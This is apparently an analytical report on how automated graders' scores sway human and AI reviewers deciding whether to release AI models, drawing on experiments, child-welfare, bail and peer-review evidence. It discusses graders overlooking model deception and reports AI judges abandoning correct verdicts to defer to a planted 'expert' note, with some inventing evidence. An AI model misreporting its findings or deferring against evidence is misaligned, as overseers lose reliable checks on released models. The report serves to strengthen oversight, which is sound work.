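Cascades are fragile, too. People in a cascade all know that it rests on what a few early people knew, so a little public evidence or a better-informed latecomer can end it. In their 1992 paper, Bikhchandani and colleagues contrast this with conformity that people enforce by punishing dissent, which small shocks don't disturb. Agreement to release a model on a set date may be just as hard to disturb if anyone who objects is held responsible for the delay.

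### What complete correction would require

Review removes a grader's bias completely if reviewers ignore the score, or if they know the bias and subtract it. In both cases, their own reading must also be unbiased, and they must be able to see the transcripts and candidate models that the grader's scores would otherwise have screened out.

Ignoring a score is hard for a reviewer who has already seen it, and it also discards any useful information the score contains. A reviewer who wrongly believes the score is unbiased, and weights it by the formula above, still has a lower average squared error than without it, as long as the bias is smaller than √(σₛ² + σᵣ²). With typical errors of 0.4 and 0.6, this limit is 0.72. Rowan's reviewer would have done better without the score because its bias was a full point, but with a bias of half a point the score would have helped.

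Subtracting the bias requires a good estimate of it, because the reviewer passes on w times any error in the developer's estimate. Such estimates are hard to reuse in other settings, since measured bias depends on the task, the models and the people who serve as the reference. Correcting the score before reviewers see it is also safer than warning them about its bias. In a review of such warnings, quoted on the economics site Econlib, Wilson and Brekke found that awareness of a biasing influence removed its effect in some studies but led people to adjust too little in others.

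The hardest condition to meet may be that the reviewer's own reading is unbiased. If she has a bias of c, her final judgement is off by w·b + (1 − w)·c on average. If she and the grader both overrate confident prose by half a point, b and c are equal and the error is half a point whatever weight she chooses. Blind review would not reduce this error, and her agreement with the grader would look like confirmation. Evaluation awareness has a similar effect, because both read the same misleading transcripts.

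The developer can let reviewers see what the grader would have withheld by drawing transcripts at random and including some failed candidates. The main obstacle is effort, since finding rare faults requires reading many transcripts.

A reviewer can reach the correct decision without removing all of the bias. Rowan's true score was 0.6 below the limit, so its reviewer only had to keep the transmitted bias below 0.6. If the automated score has a weight of 0.7 and is one point too high, models that deserve between 6.3 and 7 wrongly pass.

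## Experiments on reviewers who see a machine's verdict first

Experiments are needed to estimate how much weight reviewers give to a machine's verdict, because it can't be worked out from theory. Experimenters can show the verdict to only some people, or show people different verdicts on the same case. Their results range from slight influence to almost complete agreement with the machine. The influence was often strongest when the evidence allowed more than one reasonable answer.

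### Checking labels that an AI suggests

In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) paid 410 online crowdworkers to label excerpts from recorded community conversations. The main part of the study used 200 excerpts from New York conversations about vaccination and Covid-19, with 20 possible labels such as "mistrust or skepticism". Five people labelled each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three of them chose it. One group worked unaided. Three other groups saw labels from GPT-4, one as a plain list, one as a list marked as coming from AI, and one as highlighted answers in the form itself.

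The unaided workers chose 40% of the labels that GPT-4 had suggested, while the groups that saw the suggestions chose between 81% and 87%. Only 8% of the suggested labels were chosen by all five unaided workers, compared with 38% when the form highlighted the suggestions. Much of that agreement came from workers reading the same suggestion, so it is weaker evidence for a label than agreement among five people would normally be.

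The workers were still paying attention. All groups failed simple comprehension checks at about the same rate, and those who saw suggestions took longer per excerpt (66 to 79 seconds, against 54), partly because they also had to rate the suggestions. They generally reported understanding the task better and feeling more confident in their answers. Confidence or time spent is therefore weak evidence that a reviewer reached her own view.

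Showing the suggestions also made GPT-4 look more accurate. Schroeder and colleagues used the workers' labels as an answer key and calculated GPT-4's F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a model gives wrong labels or misses right ones. The average was 0.47 against the labels of unaided workers and 0.79 against those of workers who had seen GPT-4's suggestions as a list, although GPT-4's labels were the same in both cases. The score for Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, rose in the same way from 0.44 to 0.79.

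A developer that validates its grader against human judgements can underestimate the grader's bias if the reviewers have already seen its scores. The grader gave Larch 2.1 and the reviewers settled on 2.4, so comparing the two would put the grader's bias at −0.3, when it was actually −0.7. The more weight reviewers give the score, the smaller its bias appears, and if they adopted the bias completely, it would measure as zero.

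These labels had no definite right answers, and the workers agreed only poorly to moderately with each other, so some of the shift towards GPT-4 may have been an improvement. But GPT-4 and Llama agreed with each other more closely (0.62) than either did with the unaided workers, which suggests that the models shared an interpretation of the labels that differed from people's.

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, used a task with right answers. Their 2,784 participants each checked ten figures for greenhouse gas emissions against tables from company reports. The instructions attributed the figures to an AI, but the researchers had prepared them by hand and made four of the last seven wrong. Every participant saw the suggestions, so the experiment can't show how well people would have done without them. It does show which errors they caught:

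| Error in the suggested figure | Share of participants' answers that caught it |
|---|---|
| Misspelt or invented number | 82% |
| Number from the wrong year or emissions category | About 77% |
| Number that broke one of the definition rules | 31% |

The rules were on every screen, but applying them took some understanding of the subject. People were also bad at recognising correct figures that looked wrong. For one such figure, only 21% of answers accepted it. Reviewers of transcripts would probably do best when a single line plainly contradicts the score, and worse when they have to judge what counts as deception.

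Half the participants had to enter the right value whenever they rejected a suggestion, while the others only had to reject it. The extra work made people reject fewer suggestions. They let more wrong figures through but also changed fewer correct ones, and their overall accuracy was no worse (68%, against 66% without the requirement). A developer that makes reviewers document every objection might similarly get fewer mistaken objections but miss more real faults. In a release decision, missing a fault can have very different consequences from raising a mistaken objection, so unchanged accuracy would not be very reassuring.

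Beck and colleagues also made the first three suggestions all correct for some participants and all wrong for others. This had no clear effect on how people handled the next seven. Early errors neither lastingly reduced people's trust nor made them more careful. Participants apparently had to notice the errors themselves, and some may have missed them.

### Advice about job applicants

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, asked 528 people in the United States to screen job applicants. In each round, participants had four minutes to read five CVs and choose three people to interview. Two applicants were White and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, all with equally good work histories. The fifth was plainly unqualified. Anyone who avoided the unqualified applicant had to choose two people from one group and one from the other.

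Participants first worked without advice, then saw recommendations that they believed came from an AI. Some recommendations treated the groups equally. Others had a moderate bias, mostly modelled on real AI systems, or an extreme bias, with every member of one group recommended and nobody from the other. The bias either followed the stereotype that associates White people with high-status jobs or reversed it.

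| Advice | High-status jobs: AI favoured White applicants | High-status jobs: participants did | Low-status jobs: AI favoured White applicants | Low-status jobs: participants did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% | – | 41% |
| Equal | 50% | 49% | 50% | 54% |
| Moderate, stereotyped | 74% | 75% | 77% | 70% |
| Moderate, reversed | 26% | 25% | 24% | 23% |
| Extreme, stereotyped | 100% | 90% | 0% | 14% |
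| Extreme, reversed | 0% | 9% | 100% | 85% |

People reproduced the AI's preferences almost exactly when its advice was moderately biased, and resisted a little when the bias was extreme. For high-status jobs, reversing the extreme advice moved their choices by 81 of a possible 100 percentage points, a weight of about 0.8. Even people who rated the recommendations as poor were 44.6% less likely to favour White applicants for high-status jobs when the AI recommended only non-White applicants.

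Advice probably can't have much more influence than this. The qualified applicants were equally good, so following the AI didn't lower the quality of participants' choices, and its recommendation was often the best reason to choose one applicant over another. Each participant also saw at most two rounds of biased advice, too few to notice a pattern. Clear evidence of deception in a transcript gives a reviewer much more reason to disagree. But a reviewer who can't decide whether a transcript deserves a 4 or a 5 is in much the same position as Wilson's participants, and over 1,000 transcripts such cases could move the average considerably.

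The European Commission's Joint Research Centre found a much weaker response among professionals. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. The applicants were members of the public who had earlier done timed sums or decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals' pay depended on how well an applicant they chose had done.

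The researchers divided the professionals into three groups of similar size. The first group decided without AI. The second had a "fair" AI, which ignored gender and nationality. The third had a "generic" AI, which used both and favoured men strongly and Germans somewhat. The researchers told this group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate.

The warning did not make participants less likely to follow the AI, but neither AI had much influence. Even when an AI's grades for two applicants were two steps apart, participants chose the better-graded one only about 55% of the time, although following the advice would have earned most of them more money. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, a reluctance to use a machine's advice.

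Even weak influence was enough to reverse a bias. People who decided alone favoured women, those who used the fair AI favoured neither sex, and those who used the generic AI favoured men. The generic AI also led to discrimination against Italian applicants, while the fair AI did not remove the existing bias by nationality. EU Policy Lab (2025), in its summary of the research, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. The professionals overruled the AI very often, but no more often when it was discriminatory.

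The two hiring experiments differ in too many ways to say exactly why one group followed the AI so much more closely. The most likely reason is that applicants in the European experiment differed in age, education, income and interview score, so participants could use their own preferences. Participants also saw the AI's grade for each characteristic, which gave them something specific to disagree with.

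### Bias that remains after the advice stops

*Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023) tested a systematic error that people could easily see. In the first experiment, 169 psychology students classified 60 images of invented tissue samples as diseased or healthy, according to which of two colours was more common. Half had advice from a simulated AI, which was right about 50 of the images but always wrong about the ten in which the colours were split 40 to 60 in a particular direction.

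Students without advice misclassified an average of 0.69 of those ten images, and students with advice misclassified 2.21. The AI therefore caused about 1.5 additional errors, but the students overruled it in nearly four out of five cases where it was wrong. On the scale used for Rowan's reviewer, this is a weight of only about 0.16. Students who believed the AI was more accurate tended to copy more of its errors (a correlation of 0.56). Copying may partly have caused that belief, because people who don't check the image never discover that the AI is wrong.

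In a further experiment with 199 people, some participants classified 60 images with the AI's help and then 25 without it. They kept making the AI's errors after the help stopped. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* similarly reports that people became more biased after repeated contact with a biased AI in several other kinds of task.

This could limit how much blind review helps. If Larch's reviewers had spent months reading an earlier model's transcripts beside the same grader's scores, they might have learned to overlook the kinds of deception that the grader overlooks. Hiding its scores for Larch would stop reviewers from copying them, but their own reading could still contain some of the grader's bias. Laboratory tasks last minutes, so it is hard to know whether months of contact would strengthen the effect or give reviewers time to discover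 the grader's faults.

Warning people that an AI makes mistakes can partly protect them from its bias. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, repeated the task with 175 students. Some learned that the AI was wrong 20% of the time, some that it was right 80% of the time, and some received no information. The two figures are equivalent, but students who read about errors followed less of the AI's bad advice and acquired less of its bias. In a second experiment, with 198 people, a general warning that AI can make mistakes also reduced acquired bias.

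In a third experiment, with 243 people, participants who received advice and a warning still made more errors than those who received no advice. The value of the warning's wording is less certain, because Vicente and Matute cite earlier work by Kim and Song in which people accepted less advice after learning an AI's reliability, whether the researchers expressed it as accuracy or as error. The professionals in the European experiment also did not become more selective after a warning. Their warning may have had less effect than one about plain mistakes because it concerned discrimination and following the discriminatory AI still paid.

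### AI models as second reviewers

Developers also use AI models to check work that another grader has already scored, and these models' scores can move towards the earlier verdict. Kapetanovic and colleagues observed this in seven of the eight models that graded their 20 fixed texts. Llama 3.1 8B barely changed, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed the most. After seeing a fictitious low score, Claude lowered its scores by 0.71 points on a five-point scale, and its acceptance rate fell by 22 percentage points.

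Besides adding the low score, the researchers' prompt presented the text as a revision and gave the number of the attempt, either of which might make a judge more critical. On one piece of creative writing, GPT-4.1 gave an average score of 5.00 with no history, 4.80 when the prompt called the text a revision, and 4.36 when it also contained an attempt number and an earlier score. Whether that earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9 made almost no difference. GPT-4.1 seems to have scored the text lower because it had failed before, largely regardless of how badly.

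When GPT-4.1 scored a summary of a scientific topic, each additional point in the earlier score raised its own score by about 0.27. An instruction to disregard earlier scores almost eliminated this effect, but GPT-4.1 still scored the text 0.46 points lower than when the prompt contained no history. The drop without the instruction was about the same (0.43). Asking the model to reason step by step increased the drop to 0.63. A developer who tested the instruction only by varying the earlier score could miss the drop and conclude that the instruction had worked.

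Seeing a wrong verdict also made GPT-4.1 worse at correcting errors. Kapetanovic and colleagues gave it 222 business messages that an older classifier had mislabelled. It labelled 21.6% of them correctly when it saw only the message, but 11.3% when it also saw the wrong label. In another set, it labelled 167 messages correctly on its own, but changed its answer on 17 of them when the researchers supplied a wrong label. The instruction to disregard earlier verdicts, which had failed on another task, worked much better here, and supplying a wrong label no longer lowered accuracy.

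One remedy is to let the second reviewer examine the evidence. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) tested this with four AI judges that could run code, search databases and inspect files to decide whether another AI agent had completed its task. Each judge assessed a case three times without a hint, and the researchers took the majority verdict. They then added a note in which a "domain expert" confidently reached the opposite conclusion, and had the judge decide three more times.

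The note overturned up to 40% of a judge's correct verdicts, depending on the judge and the type of task. In one case, an agent had moved 200 customer records into a database. The judge confirmed that all 200 were there, but failed the agent because the expert had failed it. A much weaker note, whose author admitted to only skimming the work, still reversed about one in ten correct verdicts. Notes that falsely reported a failure generally did more damage than notes that falsely reported a success, though the opposite was true for one set of programming tasks.

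In 67% to 75% of the two Claude judges' harmful changes, the judge investigated, reached the right conclusion and then deferred to the note, as in the database case. The two open-weight judges more often stopped looking too early or invented evidence. A panel of three AI models, one of them also a judge under test, assigned these categories, so they may be less reliable than the count of changed verdicts. The Claude judges also changed their verdicts somewhat more often when they investigated for longer. Harder cases probably take longer and leave more room for doubt, so this doesn't prove that investigating made the judges more suggestible.

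Brown and colleagues then added a warning to one judge's instructions, saying that earlier reviews might be unreliable and that it should reach its own conclusion. With the warning, the note led the judge to reverse 5% of its correct verdicts, down from 18%, but also to correct only 12% of its mistakes, down from 30%. About a third of the corrections made without the warning had come from a better investigation, such as a check that the judge had skipped before.

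The instruction helps only if the judge is right often enough on its own. Suppose it would be right in 80 of 100 cases. The contradictory note turns about 14 of those verdicts wrong and corrects six of the other 20, leaving 72 right. With the instruction, the note turns four wrong and corrects two or three, leaving about 78 right. At these rates, the instruction helps whenever the judge would be right on its own in more than about 58% of cases.

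That calculation applies only when the notes always contradict the judge, as they did by design in the experiment. A careful human who had screened the cases would contradict the judge mostly when it was wrong. In the extreme case, where the human disputes only the 20 mistakes, the judge would correct six without the instruction and two or three with it. A developer should therefore find out how accurate its earlier reviews are before telling a later reviewer to ignore them.

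### Whether safety staff would do better

The people in these experiments were crowdworkers, students, and professionals from human resources and banking. None of the experiments tested safety staff judging a release, so applying the results to such staff requires some guesswork.

Experts seem to be susceptible too. Prior hiring experience made no detectable difference in Wilson and colleagues' experiment, although few participants may have had much of it. Vicente and Matute describe a study by Adam and colleagues in which biased advice about mental-health emergencies strongly influenced both experts and non-experts. The pathologists in Rosbach and colleagues' experiment also abandoned a few correct assessments. Schroeder and colleagues expect that specialists might reject suggestions more confidently than their crowdworkers did, but they did not test specialists.

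Safety staff should have the greatest advantage over crowdworkers on errors that can't be spotted without understanding the rules, which Beck and colleagues' participants usually missed. Staff who wrote the definition of deception are more likely to notice when a grader has misapplied it. They can also read the whole transcript, discuss it with colleagues and learn a grader's typical errors over many models. Scepticism may also help. Among participants who had completed a survey about AI a week or more earlier, those with less favourable attitudes accepted fewer wrong figures. But this is a correlation, and the sceptics also rejected more correct figures.

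Other differences suggest that the laboratory results are optimistic. More than half of the last seven figures that Beck and colleagues' participants checked were wrong, and the simulated AI gave wrong advice on one tissue sample in six. Serious failures in a model's transcripts may be much rarer, and people who almost never find an error have less reason to keep looking. Laboratory participants who rejected a verdict also faced only a few more seconds of work, whereas a reviewer who rejects a passing score may delay a launch that her colleagues have worked towards for months.

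Greater accountability might make reviewers more careful, but the experiments offer little evidence on this. Beck and colleagues offered half their participants a £0.75 bonus for being among the most accurate tenth, and it made no clear difference. A small chance of winning a small sum is quite unlike having to explain a missed fault to a board. The effect of accountability would also depend on what reviewers had to answer for. In interviews after the European experiment, professionals said they saw their role as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. Some safety staff may feel the same way. If so, they would be more likely to accept a passing score if held responsible for delays, and more likely to question it if held responsible for missed faults.

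## Evidence from other fields where people decide after seeing a score

Participants in laboratory experiments lose little by accepting an inaccurate score, but child welfare staff and judges make decisions that can seriously harm people, and academic reviewers affect careers. Researchers have studied how all three groups do their jobs with automated help, in some cases through randomised trials.

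### Wrong risk scores in child welfare

Staff at the child abuse and neglect hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a statistical tool that uses official records to score the risk to a family's children from 1 to 20. A high score means the county is more likely to place a child outside the home later, or to receive another report about the child. If the score for placement reached 18, the tool flagged the report for investigation by default, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to decide not to investigate.

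The county later discovered that some scores had been wrong because the software sometimes received zeros instead of the real figures when it looked up a family's history. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used this accident as a natural experiment, comparing the scores staff had seen with the scores the tool should have shown.

Staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score was too low, but around 30% of the others. They investigated 66% of all flagged reports, and 57% of those flagged by mistake.

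These figures show that staff didn't simply copy the tool, because they would then have treated reports with the same displayed score alike. The score could still have had some influence, since any weight below 1, in the terms used for Rowan's reviewer, would produce this pattern. Measuring the weight requires the opposite comparison, between reports that deserved the same score but were shown with different ones. De-Arteaga and colleagues made this comparison for reports that deserved a flag, and staff investigated them at about the same rate whatever score they had seen. At face value, the weight on the score in those cases was close to zero.

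However, the errors were not random. Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022), in a second paper called *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, analysed 10,946 reports from the tool's first 17 months and could partly predict the errors from the details of a case. Among reports with the same correct score, the odds of an investigation were about 70% higher if the displayed score was too low than if it was correct. A score that was too low is unlikely to have made staff more worried, so these families were probably at greater risk in ways that even the correct score missed. If the low scores did discourage investigations, that extra risk could have hidden the effect.

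The flag may have had more influence than the number. In 41 cases the tool showed a flag by mistake, and staff seemed more likely to investigate these than similar reports without one. Those investigations also led to help for the family less often. With so few cases the evidence is weak, but it is consistent with staff finding it harder to overturn a default than to disagree with a number.

Staff could correct the tool partly because they had other information. They knew what the caller had said, and they could open the county's records, which contained the correct history even when the score didn't reflect it. Many had also learned the job before the tool existed. The tool didn't explain its scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that a list of its inputs might have exposed the false zeros, but might also have persuaded staff that they didn't need to check the records.

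The tool influenced decisions overall. Before it arrived, staff investigated 58% of the reports that would have deserved a flag. Afterwards they investigated 71% of such reports, while the total share they investigated stayed at about 45%. Allegheny County's *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) reports that more of the children investigated were later judged to need further help. The staff who made that judgement had not seen the score, so they could not simply have been agreeing with it.

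Better evidence comes from a randomised trial elsewhere, *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025), which gave teams of child welfare workers access to a similar score for a random selection of 4,681 reports. Hospital admissions for injury were 21% lower among the children whose teams had access, although these teams did not investigate more families overall or more of the families with high scores. Notes from the teams' discussions suggest that the score led them to think more about other information, such as recent changes in the family. A score can therefore influence decisions without moving people's judgements closer to it, and a study that measured only agreement with the score would have missed this effect.

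A score's influence can also fade. Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, used about 130,000 observations from 2020 to 2023 to study a large county whose computer system could display the score in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones. Access to the score made teams somewhat less likely to investigate low-risk reports, but not higher-risk ones. Most of this effect came in the first months. A developer that tested its reviewers soon after introducing a grader might likewise get a result that no longer held a year later.

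### Pretrial release and selective labels

After an arrest in Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge sets the terms of the person's release until the case ends. The judge may accept a signed promise to return to court, called a signature bond, or require the person to pay cash bail to leave jail. The Public Safety Assessment uses age and criminal history to score the risks that the person will miss a court date or commit a new crime. A formula then turns the scores into a recommendation.

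In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) report what they describe as the first randomised trial of such scores in real court decisions. The judge received a printout of the scores and recommendation only if the case number was even. In every case the judge had a police officer's sworn account of the incident, and lawyers sometimes added details about the person's job, family or record.

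The preliminary data cover 1,891 cases. The judge chose a signature bond in 74.8% of cases without the printout and in 74.4% with it. These similar rates don't rule out influence, because some recommendations favored a signature bond and others didn't, so their effects could cancel out. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) found in slightly updated data that the printout raised the judge's agreement with the recommendation by 5.6 percentage points. Without the printout, the judge disagreed in slightly more than 30% of cases, so it reduced disagreements by a little under a fifth.

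It is harder to tell whether the decisions got better. Bail was unnecessary if the person would have stayed out of trouble on a signature bond, but researchers can observe this only for people who received one, which is known as the selective labels problem. Comparing crime rates among the people released in each arm of the experiment would not solve it, because a stricter judge releases safer people and so appears to choose better.

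Ben-Michael and colleagues solved part of the problem by using the randomisation. The two groups should contain the same share of people who would commit no new crime on a signature bond, even though nobody knows that share. Each of these people receives either a signature bond, which researchers can count, or unnecessary bail. If the share of them receiving a signature bond is higher in one group, the share receiving unnecessary bail must be lower by the same amount.

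In the preliminary figures, the share of people who received a signature bond and committed no new crime was 52.4% without the printout and 53.1% with it. Unnecessary bail, whatever its actual rate, was therefore 0.7 percentage points less common with the printout. The share who received a signature bond and committed a new crime can be counted directly, and was 22.4% without the printout and 21.3% with it. Differences this small could easily be due to chance, and Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant improvement in the judge's decisions.

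The researchers also estimated what would have happened if the recommendation alone had decided each case. The trial didn't test this, so they could estimate only a range, but the whole range indicated more unnecessary bail. The recommendations were too harsh, and the judge was right to reject many of them.

*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) summarises the full trial, which ran from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. Among people with a score of 5 out of 6 for new crime, the printout reduced the share who received a signature bond from 58% to 45%. Although the printout changed these decisions, the overall rate of new crime was almost the same with it (28%) as without it (27%). Danser and colleagues suspect that the tool distinguished poorly between levels of risk, and that bail changed the behaviour of only about 5%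 of people.

This result is fairly typical. *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in judicial decisions, finds that such tools have changed judges' pretrial and sentencing decisions only modestly, if at all.

### AI assistance in academic peer review

Academic conferences, like release review, have two stages. Several reviewers score a paper, then more senior researchers, called area chairs, weigh the reviews and recommend whether to accept it. If AI makes some of the reviewers' scores too generous, the area chairs have a chance to correct them.

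The people who decided which papers to accept at ICLR 2024, a large machine-learning conference, seem not to have fully corrected for higher scores from AI-assisted reviews. *The AI Review Lottery* (Russo Latona, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) estimates, using detection software, that at least 15.8% of the conference's 28,028 reviews involved AI assistance. These reviews scored papers 0.14 points higher, on a ten-point scale, than human reviews of the same papers. The researchers then matched papers that had exactly one AI-assisted review with papers on similar topics that had none. The papers in each pair had the same number of reviews and identical scores from all but one reviewer. Those with an AI-assisted review were 3.1 percentage points more likely to be accepted, and 4.9 points more likely if their other scores were borderline.

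Matching the papers does not account for differences between reviewers. People who use AI for reviewing may be busier or more generous than those who don't, and might have given higher scores anyway. The software also could not distinguish reviewers who asked AI for a verdict from those who used it only to improve their English.

*Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial at ICML 2026, another large machine-learning conference, in which banning language models from reviewing had almost no effect on acceptance rates or average scores. The trial compared the ban with a rule that let reviewers use language models to understand papers and polish text, but not to judge the work. The organisers applied the ban to a random tenth of the 16,877 papers whose authors had accepted either rule. The acceptance rate was 27.0% under the ban and 26.5%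 under the permissive rule, and the average scores were 3.31 and 3.32 out of 6.

The trial randomised the rule, not the use of AI, and many reviewers broke the rule. In an anonymous survey, 22.5% of those under the ban admitted using a language model, and 36.5% of those under the permissive rule admitted a use it prohibited. In a second comparison, where Kim and colleagues assigned the rules to reviewers at random, detection software classed 48% of reviews as human-written under the ban and 35% under the permissive rule. Because this gap was only 13 percentage points, any effect of AI assistance on scores would appear at about an eighth of its true size. The 0.14-point effect found at ICLR would appear as less than 0.02 points, which is within the margin of error of about 0.07.

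The acceptance rates are more informative. According to the detection software, papers under the permissive rule had on average about 0.8 more AI-assisted reviews than those under the ban. If each review raised the chance of acceptance by 3.1 percentage points, as at ICLR, the permissive papers' acceptance rate should have been about 2.6 points higher. It was 0.5 points lower, with a margin of error of just over 2 points. The ICLR estimate therefore probably doesn't apply to ICML, perhaps because it partly reflects the kind of reviewer who used AI in 2024.

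Conferences have also tried giving AI an official role. Kim and colleagues describe a randomised study by Thakkar and colleagues of more than 20,000 reviews at ICLR 2025, in which 27% of the reviewers who received automated feedback revised their reviews. The feedback made reviews longer and, according to blinded evaluators, more informative. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) describes a pilot at the AAAI-26 conference that generated AI reviews for less than $1 per paper. Survey respondents preferred the AI reviews to human ones on several criteria, including technical accuracy. This gives area chairs a reason to take AI reviews seriously, so it is worth measuring how much the reviews change decisions, which a survey of preferences can't do.

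### Two rulings on later human decisions

Two court rulings also address when a human decision still rests on an earlier judgement, although neither concerns the release of AI models.

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sends the scores to banks. EU data protection law restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and significantly affect a person. SCHUFA argued that it only produced the score and that the bank made the decision. In case C-634/21 (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that producing the score is an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract with the person. The court reasoned that people would otherwise have a gap in their legal protection, because the bank usually could not explain the score and the agency would not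 have to.

The court did not say how much reliance counts as strong. It used the German court's finding that a poor score led banks to refuse a consumer loan in almost all cases. This is good evidence of influence, but it doesn't prove influence in the sense used here, because a bank might have refused many of the same people based on its own information. The ruling also does not ban credit scores, and the law allows exceptions, for example with the person's explicit consent. The law protects individuals from decisions about themselves, whereas a developer's release decision is about its own model.

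*Staub v. Proctor Hospital* (US Supreme Court, 2011) concerned human bias rather than a machine's. Vincent Staub, a hospital technician and army reservist, had two supervisors who were hostile to his military duties. One accused him of breaking the terms of an earlier disciplinary warning. The hospital's head of human resources, who did not share their hostility, reviewed his file and dismissed him. An appeals court ruled for the hospital because she had not relied blindly on the supervisors.

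The Supreme Court rejected that test. It held that an employer is liable if a supervisor, motivated by hostility to military service, acts with the intent to cause a dismissal or similar penalty, and that act is a proximate (sufficiently direct) cause of the penalty. An independent investigation does not by itself remove this liability. The employer is not liable if the investigation leads to dismissal for reasons unrelated to the supervisor's biased act. But the supervisor's biased report may remain a cause if the investigator considers it without establishing that dismissal was justified apart from it.

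The same distinction applies to Larch's reviewers. Reading 40 transcripts matters less than whether those transcripts gave them sufficient grounds for approval without the grader's 2.1. The legal rule itself does not cover this case. The court was interpreting a statute that protects people who serve in the armed forces, and its rule requires a supervisor who intends harm, whereas a grader can be biased without anyone intending it. The court also declined to decide whether an employer would be liable for the bias of a co-worker who was not a supervisor.

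### How model release differs

| | Child welfare | Pretrial release | Peer review | Model release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of decisions | 10,946 in 17 months | 1,891 in a year | 23,918 in one round | A few major models a year per developer |
| Evidence besides the score | The call and the family's records | Police account and lawyers' statements | The paper itself | Transcripts, expert tests and staff's own use |
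| Feedback | Home visits, if staff investigate | Later conduct, if the person is released | Little, and slow | Users' complaints and incidents, if the model is released |
| Main pressure | Limited staff | Public safety and the cost of jail | Too many papers | Launch dates and competitors |

The most obvious difference is that AI developers make few releases. Dane County could withhold the recommendation in half its cases and compare the averages, but a developer that did this with four releases a year would learn almost nothing. The developer has far more decisions to study about single transcripts, where reviewers may see thousands of a grader's scores. But those decisions matter less, and reviewers who readily correct one transcript's score may still hesitate to stop a launch.

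Developers face the selective labels problem too when they decide on releases. Users may discover within days that a developer should have withheld a model, as they did with GPT-4o, but nobody finds out when a withheld model would have been safe. OpenAI cannot observe how GPT-6.1 Astra would have behaved with the public. Releasing a model to a small group first would give some evidence, though selected users may behave differently from everyone else. Developers also rarely have anyone like Allegheny County's investigators, who judged each family's needs without seeing the score.

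Independent information probably matters most. Hotline staff heard the call regardless of the score, and the fault in the tool did not alter the records they consulted. Reviewers of a model often read transcripts that the grader selected, from scenarios that another model ran. Their closest equivalent to the call is their own experience of using the model. But a caller describes a specific danger to a child, while testers may have only a vague impression, as OpenAI's testers did with the GPT-4o update. Release reviewers are therefore likely to correct faulty scores less reliably than hotline staff did, unless they have evidence of comparable quality that did not pass through the grader.

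Commercial pressure makes the comparison less favourable still, because it gives a developer's staff more reason to question a fail than a pass. Developers also have reasons to fear releasing a harmful model, but that harm is uncertain, while a delay has an immediate cost. A child welfare agency has reasons to question both high and low scores, since it may face a scandal if it misses a case of abuse, and needless investigations harm families and waste scarce staff time. Allegheny County's flag also made the more cautious choice the default, whereas a pass in automated tests makes release the default.

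## How to measure a score's influence on a decision

The Dane County trial could measure the effect of the printout because the judge saw it in some cases and not in others. A developer can run a similar test by showing the score to only some of its reviewers. It first has to decide whether to measure the effect on ratings or on decisions, because a score can change many ratings without changing any decision.

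### Weight, flips and transmitted bias

The weight on the score is the share of a change in the automated score that carries over to reviewers' average rating of the same transcripts. Multiplying this weight by the grader's bias gives the transmitted bias, which is the bias that reaches the reviewers' ratings. Estimating the transmitted bias takes two studies. One measures how much reviewers follow the score, and the other compares the grader with expert readers who haven't seen its output.

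The flip share is the proportion of decisions that would change under a different score. Comparing approval rates between two groups of reviewers shown different scores gives only the net change. Suppose raising the score turns 12 of 100 rejections into approvals, but also makes reviewers suspicious enough to reject 2 of 100 cases they would have approved. Across the 200 cases, 14 decisions flip, but approvals rise by only 10.

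When the reviewer is an AI model, researchers can count flipped decisions directly, because the model can judge the same case twice without remembering the first time. Kapetanovic and colleagues did this with GPT-4.1. People remember cases, so the share of their decisions that flip is usually harder to estimate.

The flip share also depends on how the weight varies between reviewers. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* cites a warning by Soll and Larrick that an average weight can hide a mixture of strategies. Rowan deserved a 6.4, got a 7.4 and needed more than 7 to be approved. If every reviewer gives the score a weight of 0.3, they all write 6.7 and reject the model. If 30% of reviewers copy the score and the rest ignore it, the average weight is still 0.3, but 30% of them write 7.4 and approve the model.

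### Why agreement measures none of these

Agreement is easy to calculate from existing files. *Knowing About Knowing (2023)* defines the agreement fraction as the number of decisions that match the system's, divided by all decisions. But an accurate reviewer and an accurate grader will often agree even if neither sees the other's judgment, so agreement alone doesn't show that the score influenced the decision.

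In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), clinicians chose the treatment an AI recommended about 42% of the time when they saw the recommendation and 33% of the time when they didn't. Seeing the recommendation therefore raised agreement by about nine percentage points, and most of the matches would probably have occurred without it.

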